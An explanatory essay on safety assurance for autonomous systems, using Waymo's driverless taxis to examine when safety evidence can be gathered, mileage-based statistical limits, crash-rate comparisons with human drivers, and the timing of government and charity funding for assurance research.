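# Commercial deployment of autonomous systems and the timing of safety assurance

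## What does it mean to assure an autonomous system, and when can it be done?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions in an open environment without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, many drones, and the AI agents that now operate software for users. A welding robot on an assembly line does not qualify, because its owners control nearly everything it can encounter. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call such a machine automated rather than autonomous.

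Companies often put autonomous systems into service while engineers are still working out how to show that they are safe. Critics usually complain that commercial pressure delays safety work and that late safety work costs more than early work would have. Either claim could be true without the other. Testing them requires first establishing what the safety work consists of and when anyone could have done it.

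Waymo's driverless taxi service is a good running example. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo has also published a good deal about how it decides that a car is ready. Because the company is describing its own procedures, and much of the material leaves out the results, it is better evidence of what assurance involves than of how well Waymo does it.

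### The basic terms

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "Acceptably safe" allows for some risk and is usually phrased as "absence of unreasonable risk". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that notion in both the United Nations and the European Union rules it examines, with human driving as the baseline.

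Assurance depends on a system's stated use as much as on the machine. A driverless car is approved only for certain places, speeds, weather and tasks, which engineers call its operational design domain. Good results in dry Phoenix are weak evidence that the car will be safe in Denver in snow. Assurance can also cover more than the car. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, covers the whole ride service, including dispatch, roadside help and the remote staff who advise a car in difficulty.

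Assurance involves both verification and validation, which people often confuse. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. If the specification requires a car to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees, verification means checking that the car does so. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real use. A car that passes every verification test can still fail validation, for example if ten feet is too short on a wet hill or if the specification doesn't count a child on a scooter as a pedestrian.

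The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned parts. They start from a claim such as "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague for evidence to support directly, and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. They also list "defeaters", the reasons someone might doubt a claim, so that the argument has to answer them. Safety cases can be long, and *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions one for surveillance on airport surfaces that ran to 200 pages in its preliminary form. They can also come late. According to the Waymo paper, older industries often carried out this sort of analysis only after a disaster.

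### From concept to update

Safety work can happen at seven points: concept, design, training, testing, limited release, full service and every later update. The engineering alone shows roughly which choices are still open at each point, but measuring how much more expensive it has become to change the others requires cost data.

At the concept stage the maker has spent little and can change almost anything, including what the product is. Reversing such a basic choice after launch means building a different product. Waymo's biggest choice was to leave out the human driver altogether. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, trace this decision to early tests of systems that relied on a person to step in, which persuaded the company that relying on a person was the worse option.

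Developers choose an autonomous system's physical parts at the design stage. Waymo orders its base vehicles with redundant brake and steering actuators, so that one failure need not leave a driverless car unable to stop or turn. A second actuator can simply be included in the purchase specification at this stage, but adding one to a fleet already on the road requires a retrofit, a safety change to a system already built, trained or in service, on each car. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, also belongs at the design stage, when its findings can still change the design.

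During training, engineers can still easily change what the system learns from. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that the company adapts into a driver, a simulator, and a "critic" that flags poor driving. Smaller versions of the driver then run in the cars. Engineers can add examples of a rare hazard or adjust the rewards and penalties in simulation. The sensors are harder to change by this stage, because they recorded the existing driving data.

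Testing takes place in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving, which it uses to test events that would be dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. One criterion compares the software with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver, in conflicts that other road users start. If a release candidate fails in simulation, the company loses engineering time and perhaps misses a launch date, but passengers do not yet depend on the software, and the company can still change both the software and its planned operating limits.

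A limited release exposes few people to the system. According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo starts in a new place with manual driving, then moves to automated driving with a trained operator aboard, and then to driverless operation. In early 2020, its Arizona service gave between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent were driverless. At that scale, a company can return operators to the cars or shrink the service area without much disruption.

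Changing an autonomous system is harder once it is in full service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Waymo was gradually opening rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities. Software remains cheap to distribute across a fleet. A tighter operating limit is still easy to program, but it now strands customers and loses fares, and the cost of a hardware change multiplies with the number of cars.

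Part of the assurance sequence repeats after the first deployment. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the same readiness analysis before each safety-relevant software update, new area or new vehicle. These changes come quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion of that size within a week. A safety check for a new district happens after Waymo's first driverless ride but before the district opens, so any claim that safety work came "late" has to specify which deployment it means.

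Some work is also planned for after release. In the 2025 criteria, Waymo's reviewers predict collision rates before a release and then compare the predictions with what happens on the road, which requires data from after the release.

### Why learned components break the older routine

For ordinary machinery and software, engineers follow a process called the V-model. On the left side of the V, they write requirements for the whole system and divide them into requirements for each part. On the right side, they test the parts, and then the whole system, against those requirements. The model needs to be extended to cover AI, and *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) attempts to do this.

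The usual assurance process relies on knowing how parts fail. Hardware obeys physical laws and conventional code obeys logical ones, so engineers know what to test. A learned component gets its behaviour from training data. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar of industrial and academic specialists, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a comparable theory of how such components operate.

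The written requirements are also incomplete. An engineer can write "stop for pedestrians" but cannot write down every pattern of pixels that amounts to a pedestrian. As Sivakumar and colleagues point out, the training examples define that instead. A kind of pedestrian missing from millions of images is much harder for a reviewer to notice than a clause missing from a specification, and the verifier has no complete document to check the system against.

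Repairing a learned system also differs from repairing conventional code, where an engineer finds the faulty line and edits it. At Waymo, the critic flags a bad manoeuvre, and the company generates better alternatives as training data, retrains the driver, tests it in simulation and puts it through safety review. Retraining that improves a left turn might change behaviour at a motorway merge, so some of the evidence for the previous version no longer applies after each update. This is presumably why the 2025 criteria include comparing each release's predicted collision performance with that of earlier releases.

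Waymo's partial answer is a separate layer of onboard software that, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), checks every path the driving system proposes against physical constraints and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says the layer is needed because even the best models hallucinate and a car in traffic cannot be reloaded like a web page. The layer probably helps, since engineers can specify a physical limit far more completely than they can specify a pedestrian. But Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, and the 2024 seminar's participants thought that AI-based monitors would make the safety argument harder.

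Even a maker with plenty of evidence must decide when it has enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driverless testing at several companies, identifies this as the most fundamental difficulty and reports no generally effective solution. Makers cannot rely on accident counts alone before launch because, as Leahy and colleagues observe, collecting them means running an unverified system on the road for a long time.

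### Assuring a product and inventing the methods

When Waymo gathers evidence that its taxis are safe in Denver, it is assuring one product. The evidence applies to a particular service under particular conditions, and Waymo can recover what it spends through fares. Assurance research, by contrast, creates the methods, tools and standards used to assure many systems. Once a method is public, every maker can use it, including those that did not help fund it.

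The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues are assurance research in this sense, because Dstl, a British defence research body, paid for them and anyone may read them. Companies contribute too. Waymo's staff wrote the twelve release criteria so that makers with other technology could adopt them. They left out the targets and numerical benchmarks, reasoning that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The seminar participants noted that firms treat their training data as a competitive edge and keep it private, which makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate the resulting models.

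The distinction matters for timing because a company can deploy a system before running a test that already exists, but a whole industry can also deploy before anyone has invented the test it needs. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, described the science of assurance as still an active research area and found no coordinated national programme for it.

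### Four things that people call late safety work

Safety work done after launch comes in at least four kinds, and they point to quite different causes.

- Deferred assurance is assurance that a maker could have done before deployment and left until after it. Imagine a taxi company that can already simulate icy bridges, opens in a cold city, and runs the simulations the following month.
- Some work had no known method at the time of launch. If researchers find a sound way to test a learned pedestrian detector in 2028, a company that applies it to cars from 2026 is late only in the sense that the calendar is.
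- Some faults come to light only through use. Waymo maintains that driving without a human aboard brings out situations that simulation and supervised driving smooth over.
- Routine maintenance covers such things as new maps, security patches and replacement sensors. It would go on however thorough the original assurance had been.

Only deferred assurance is evidence that companies postpone safety work, so a count of recalls or patches that combines all four will overstate postponement, possibly by a lot.

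Real cases are hard to sort into these kinds. Waymo sells driverless rides, so it has an interest in the view that certain lessons can be learned only from driverless miles. But the seminar participants, who came from many organisations, agreed that some unknowns are unavoidable in the open world, so the general point looks sound. A particular fault may still have been discoverable before launch. Judging whether it was requires knowing which tests the maker had at the time and what they would have shown.

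The lack of an assurance method is also a weak excuse for launching without assurance. A company that does so hasn't postponed any work it could have done, but it still chose to launch. According to the seminar's report, the present state of knowledge limits learned components to functions whose failure people are willing to accept. And if commercial priorities left the research short of resources in earlier years, the lack of a method itself has a commercial cause.

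Developers can also defer a small part of assurance, and do so openly. Under Waymo's verification criterion, reviewers assess the risk of every requirement that has not yet passed its checks, and track those rated above "Very Low". This seems to allow a release with some verification unfinished, provided someone has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Whether this is prudent or lax depends on those judgements, which Waymo does not publish.

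### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

The claim that commercial pressure causes delays in assurance gains support if makers put off tests they could have run, and if they do so more often when a rival is close, cash is short or they have promised a launch date. Internal schedules and messages can show directly why a maker delayed a test. The claim loses support if makers under heavy pressure test as early as those under little, or if most delays occur because makers lacked a test method or could not have discovered the faults. Pressure might even bring safety work forward, since a taxi company can lose its permits and passengers after a bad crash.

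The cost multiplier tests the claim that delay makes assurance more expensive. It is the cost of doing a piece of safety work late divided by the cost of doing it early, and only values well above one support the claim. Workshop organisers such as Topcu and colleagues assert that weak assurance leads to higher costs and more patching after delivery, but this is informed opinion, with no measurement to support it. The multiplier is hard to measure because hardly anyone does the same piece of work both early and late. Researchers instead compare different faults, and the ones found late may be difficult faults that would have been expensive to fix at any time.

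Whether companies postpone safety work under pressure is a separate question from how much more that work costs when done late. A company might postpone a test, fix the resulting fault with a cheap software update, and lose nothing. Late work might instead be ruinously expensive, and companies might rarely postpone it because they know this. The multiplier also counts only the cost of the safety work itself. If a postponed test would have prevented a crash, the multiplier leaves out the harm to the injured pedestrian, so a delay that adds little to the engineering budget may still leave everyone else worse off.

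## How much safety evidence can be gathered before deployment?

Some safety evidence can only be gathered once a system is in use, and the best argument for this starts from how rare road deaths are. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show through driving that its car does no worse, a company must drive it far enough for a record without deaths to be meaningful evidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that distance in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND.

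### The mileage problem

Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance, r, of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is then (1 − r)ⁿ. Once n is large enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent for a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers, a clean record would be a surprise from such a car. A developer with a clean record can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its car is no worse than they are. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives the distance:

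n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost −3 and, when r is tiny, ln(1 − r) is almost −r. At the human death rate, the required distance without a death is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test fleet, which had 55 cars by the time of the RAND report, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. At that pace, 275 million miles would have taken more than a thousand years.

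Any death raises the mileage needed to support the claim. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components. That lower standard would reduce the requirement to 64 million miles without a death.

The calculation gives a different result for a current robotaxi fleet. Waymo says it drives over 4 million miles a week. This is consistent with its cumulative totals. EVwire, a trade newsletter, reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June. The table applies a pace of 4 million miles a week to the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated, all at 95 percent confidence.

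| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles, 16 months | 3.9 million miles, 1 week | 1.6 million miles, 3 days |
| Its own rate to within 20 percent, if close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles, 42 years | 125 million miles, 7 months | 51 million miles, 3 months |
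| A rate lower than the human one, if truly 20 percent better | 11.3 billion miles, 54 years | 161 million miles, 9 months | 65 million miles, 4 months |

The bottom row also requires 80 percent power, so a fleet that really is 20 percent better would pass the test four times in five.

The requirement for billions of miles comes from trying to detect a small advantage. If a fleet truly caused 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, it would have about an 87 percent chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that allowed up to two deaths. Waymo could cover that distance in under three years. It has driven nearly 275 million miles, but says that is still too few for a statistically significant claim about fatal crashes in the places where it operates. The American death rate is also only a rough target for a city taxi service, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and motorways, and it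 changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Waymo can drive 4 million miles a week because it sells rides, and that revenue pays for collecting direct evidence about deaths. The argument that such evidence must wait for deployment therefore seems correct.

The argument is much weaker for injuries and ordinary crashes. A hundred test cars with trained operators aboard could cover 3.9 million miles in about two months. Those miles are harder to interpret, because an operator who takes the wheel may prevent a crash that the developer wanted to count. Developers therefore reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention. This gives useful evidence but depends on the reconstruction being right.

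### When the software changes

The mileage formula works only if the risk per mile stays constant, and each retrained model can change that risk. At Waymo's pace, a release that stayed on the road for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. If nobody died, that release's own record would rule out only a death rate above about 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

In most of its research, Waymo pools its driverless miles across software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too little data in each part and that recent driving makes up most of the total anyway. It also points out that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool data from several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected crash rates so far, but the average could stay good for some time after a bad update. To decide whether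 the next release is safe, Waymo relies on the checks in its safety case. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes adding up miles across software upgrades as a problem still without a good answer.

Miles driven before a change still provide some evidence of safety, though how much depends on what else engineers know about the change. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system safety specialists, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor and colleagues instead ask how far driving increases the confidence that a developer could justify beforehand.

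Suppose two developers' fleets have each driven 100 million miles on public roads without a death. For simplicity, assume each fleet is either as safe as human drivers or three times as deadly. Before launch, one developer had done thorough engineering work and could justify 90 percent confidence that its cars were as safe as human drivers, while the other could justify only 50 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the first developer's confidence rises to about 99 percent and the second's to about 90 percent. The second developer therefore needed 100 million miles on public roads to reach the confidence the first had before launch.

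### What can stand in for miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods alongside road testing, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. Each provides evidence that ordinary driving cannot, but none directly measures how often people will die.

Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each driver in turn with its own system. It reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about human mistakes, but a machine may also crash where no person would, and a set of human crashes contains no such cases. More generally, Leahy and colleagues note that designers cannot model features of the world that they do not know about.

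A closed track adds real brakes, tyres and sensors. Controlled testing works very well for devices such as curtain airbags because, as Kalra and Paddock note, engineers can define the conditions they will face and recreate them in a laboratory. A developer can likewise send a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked van. The 3/r rule applies here too, so 100 runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the car fails this test less than about 3 percent of the time. The developer still can't tell from these runs how often pedestrians step out like that in Phoenix, or what else happens there that nobody thought to stage.

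Formal proof, unlike testing, can cover every case that a mathematical model allows. For complex systems, however, engineers often have to prove things about a simplified model instead of the system itself. It is also hard to connect proofs about different parts of the system. A proof that the planning software always brakes for a detected pedestrian does not protect a pedestrian the camera fails to detect. Leahy and colleagues want engineers to break down an overall target, such as fewer than one accident per million hours, into requirements for the sensors, brakes and control software. Someone then has to verify that meeting all the requirements would meet the target, and the methods for doing this with autonomous systems still need research.

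Less severe crashes are the most tempting substitute for fatal ones as safety evidence because they are much more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, used RAND's own graph to argue that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could cover that distance in a year. He also pointed out that self-driving cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

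Estimating fatal crash rates from minor crashes works if the two keep roughly the same proportion as in human driving, which may not hold. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared American crash reports on automated vehicles with a national sample of crashes reported to the police. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated-vehicle crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56. The ranges reflect different ways of deciding which automated-vehicle crashes were serious enough to compare. Jang used a language model to classify the crash reports, and the result for turning crashes depends more heavily on that classification. A different mix of crashes could raise or lower the number of minor crashes per death.

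Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update, or a power cut that knocks out traffic signals, could affect hundreds of identical cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly fail one at a time. A million miles without an incident would give little warning of such a failure.

### The case for early release

Waiting to deploy may be a mistake if it cannot produce the evidence. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and her colleague David Groves, makes this case quantitatively. It compares allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

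In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the model they used. A user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, and how fast driverless cars will spread and improve. The user also chooses whether cars already sold can receive the improvements. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars.

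RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures RAND examined. With early release, cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, and become about 90 percent safer by 2035. They take 40 years to account for 80 percent of all miles, and by 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. With late release, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only an estimated 580,000 lives.

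Kalra and Groves found that releasing autonomous vehicles earlier saved more lives over the long term in every scenario they tried, and over the shorter term in nearly all of them, according to passages of their report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

The case for early deployment depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Each mile they drive in place of a person then reduces expected deaths, so deploying them earlier saves more lives. The second is that cars improve faster when many people use them. In Kalra and Groves's example, cars released early become nearly perfect in 2035, five years before the cars that regulators held back. Faster improvement is plausible, since developers can train on what their fleets encounter.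 But Kalra and Groves assumed the rate of improvement, and they state in their documentation that the model does not predict it. A developer might also learn many of the same lessons from a large supervised fleet, at greater expense but with less risk to other people.

The estimate also leaves out what might happen after a bad crash. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else, and suggested that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company developing driverless vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's car. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work, which went through peer review.

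The most serious objection is that someone has to know the car is 10 percent safer before releasing it, and that claim itself needs assurance. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to establish a 10 percent reduction in deaths at 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. Waymo would need some 245 years to do this at its present pace. RAND's Kalra acknowledged that the field still needed a way to tell when cars reach a given level of safety before they are in wide use.

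The study therefore does not justify releasing a car whose safety is unknown. If the car is worse than human drivers, early release causes additional deaths from the first day, and the number of lives saved later depends on how soon the car improves. Koopman and Widen regard this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, who did not agree to it. They point to a pedestrian's death during testing in 2018, which came after far fewer test miles than human drivers average per fatal crash. They worry that companies will use the promise of saving lives later to excuse hurried work now.

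The two RAND studies are easier to reconcile if the threshold for deployment is that a car be much safer than human drivers. A developer may be able to show from injuries, ordinary crashes and simulation that its car is several times safer, even if it cannot yet measure the rate of deaths. At that point, delaying deployment would probably lead to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites the RAND research to explain why it does not wait for perfection, but whether the research justifies that decision depends on Waymo's safety record.

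### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on the same kinds of roads, excluding motorways, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police reports. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported.

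The counts below come from its figures through June 2026. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exact, so they don't account for any error in that rate.

| Crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
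| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covered 56.7 million miles and found significantly fewer crashes for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes between vehicles that caused an injury were 96 percent less frequent, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. Several of the researchers work for Waymo.

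The independent check is more modest but supports the same conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Based on crash reports, it counts only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that measure, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes that caused injury. The injury figure nearly matches Waymo's own.

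The results varied by city. IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo's figure and the IIHS figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so both can be right, but anyone quoting a single percentage for Waymo's safety should say which crashes and years it covers.

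Much of the disagreement among analysts is about which human drivers to compare Waymo's cars with. The average American driver is sometimes drunk and often in an old car, whereas Waymo's cars are new and well maintained. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the car therefore seems to explain little of the difference. Sobriety is harder to adjust for because nobody has good figures for how many miles sober people drive. Waymo has not published a comparison of its crash rate with theirs.

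Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because a driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 28 percent of the automated vehicles' more serious crashes involved an injury, against 66 percent for human drivers. When he looked only at automated vehicles with passengers, the figure rose to 44 percent, so occupancy accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent gap. He had only 167 such crashes, from several companies.

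Jang measured how often a crash causes injury once it has happened, while Waymo counts injury crashes per mile, so Jang's finding does not mean that Waymo's 82 percent should shrink by 42 percent. Waymo also replies, fairly convincingly, that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

The source of the data is a harder problem, because operators write the federal crash reports themselves. In Jang's sample, the recorded points of contact showed the automated vehicle striking the other one in 26 crashes, but a language model reading the operators' descriptions identified only 7 of them. Only some operators publish their mileage, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox and others that did not. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

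The evidence of fewer injuries with Waymo's cars is now strong for the city streets where they have driven most. It does not necessarily apply to motorways, snow or another company's cars. A system with a good average safety record can also have a dangerous fault, and Waymo has had to recall its software more than once.

### Gradual release of AI models

Some developers of general-purpose AI models make a similar argument. Under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment," the company releases models in stages, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to later models. As with cars, the argument has force because millions of users will try things that no internal test team would think of.

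AI agents that write software, answer medical questions and handle people's email have no obvious benchmark comparable to human drivers' 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so it is hard to say what a clean record would prove or how long it would have to be. Harm can also be harder to detect. A car crash leaves wreckage and usually a report, but a developer may never hear about a harmful answer, or may hear only after people have acted on it many times. Since every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses, a method of misuse that works on one copy will often work on all of them by the following day.

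## Who pays for assurance research, and when does the money come?

Governments and charities pay for most of the large assurance research programmes that publish their budgets. The dates of those programmes help show whether the methods were already being developed before driverless cars carried passengers, or whether funders were reacting to cars already on the road.

### The main programmes

DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that existing safety standards were developed mainly for systems with a human in control, and that assurance methods assumed a system would stop learning once it entered service (DARPA, 2017).

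In his briefing to prospective bidders, Neema said the best verification and simulation methods then available suited only non-learning systems in well-understood surroundings. His table of example targets listed "N/A" for the number of learned components those methods could handle. By the last phase, he hoped to verify systems with four to six learned components and to cut the number of physical trials required for assurance, then 10,000 to 100,000, by a factor of 1,000.

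DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the programme in the 2018 budget year and $17.5 million in 2019, and requests $25.6 million for 2020. Over the same period, the wider budget line for artificial intelligence grew faster, from $69.2 million to $161.2 million, so the programme's share fell from 23 to 16 percent. This comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the wider line also paid for research on AI systems that can explain their decisions, which serves a related purpose.

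In Britain, the first large sum came from a charity, Lloyd's Register Foundation. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018) lists £10 million from the Foundation and about £2 million from the University of York, under a contract that began in January 2018. Two years earlier, a review for the Foundation had found that assuring and regulating robots was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them, according to the university's announcement of the money. The Foundation owns Lloyd's Register, a business that inspects and certifies ships, so some of its £10 million probably came from fees companies paid for assurance.

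The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists 26 demonstration projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained under the programme, which ran until 2023. These figures measure activity, and it would be more useful to know how many manufacturers changed how they test.

A successor opened in April 2024, according to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. Its director, John McDermid, said in the university's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* that companies were starting to deploy these systems at scale. The centre made assurance after deployment one of its research priorities.

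UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funder, committed £33 million to a programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) records the call for seven research groups, which would share up to £20.5 million over 42 months. A £12 million hub followed in June 2020, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). UKRI acknowledged in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* that deployment had already begun.

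In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in partnership with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, with up to $20 million in funding. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the £15 million Alignment Project, which funds research into making advanced AI systems behave as their developers intend. The project's partners include the AI company Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

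Money specifically for assurance research has become harder to identify as funders include this work in general AI research. In 2022, DARPA called for systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, partly to make them easier to trust. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, from 2023, also covers training for AI and data science workers, so counting all of it as assurance research would overstate the funding.

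### Did research come before deployment?

The table lists these programmes alongside the main standards and some commercial milestones. UL 4600 covers safety cases for vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, as when a working camera misreads a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

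| Year | Assurance research | Standards | Commercial milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| 2018 | DARPA's Assured Autonomy ($58.8 million over three budget years, including the 2020 request); York's programme (£12 million) | | Waymo starts charging for rides, with an operator in the car |
| 2019 | | ISO/PAS 21448 | |
| 2020 | UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (£33 million) | UL 4600 (April) | Waymo opens driverless rides to the paying public in Phoenix (October) |
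| 2022 | DARPA's planned end date | ISO 21448 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (up to $20 million); York's programme ends | | |
| 2024 | York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (£10 million) | ISO/PAS 8800 | |
| 2025 | AI Security Institute's Alignment Project (£15 million) | | |

Assurance research preceded deployment if deployment is dated from October 2020. By then, DARPA and York had been funding work for about two years, and UL 4600 was six months old. But this research began nine years after Google started its project in 2009. The gap at DARPA was longer. It held the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, in 2005 and announced Assured Autonomy twelve years later. In that announcement, it described modern driverless cars as descendants of the Grand Challenge research.

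Counting from the early starting dates is somewhat unfair to the funders. Neural networks became dominant in machine vision only after 2012, so a programme on how to verify them would have had little to study in 2009.

The end dates of research programmes are probably a better guide than their start dates, since developers need finished methods. DARPA planned its final demonstration for 2022, and York's first programme ran until 2023. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, before either date. In January of that year, DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) said that formal safety assurances "still lag behind" the technology. The standard written specifically for AI in vehicles came four years after Waymo's service opened. Research funding roughly kept pace with deployment, but most of the results came after it.

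DARPA's programme did produce some useful results along the way, including a public toolbox and a competition in verifying neural networks, both listed in *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*. Waymo had its own methods in 2020, and nothing in the table shows that it was waiting for DARPA's.

The order is clearer for general-purpose AI models. Researchers were writing about the dangers of advanced AI well before ChatGPT, but the American and British programmes in the table began after its release.

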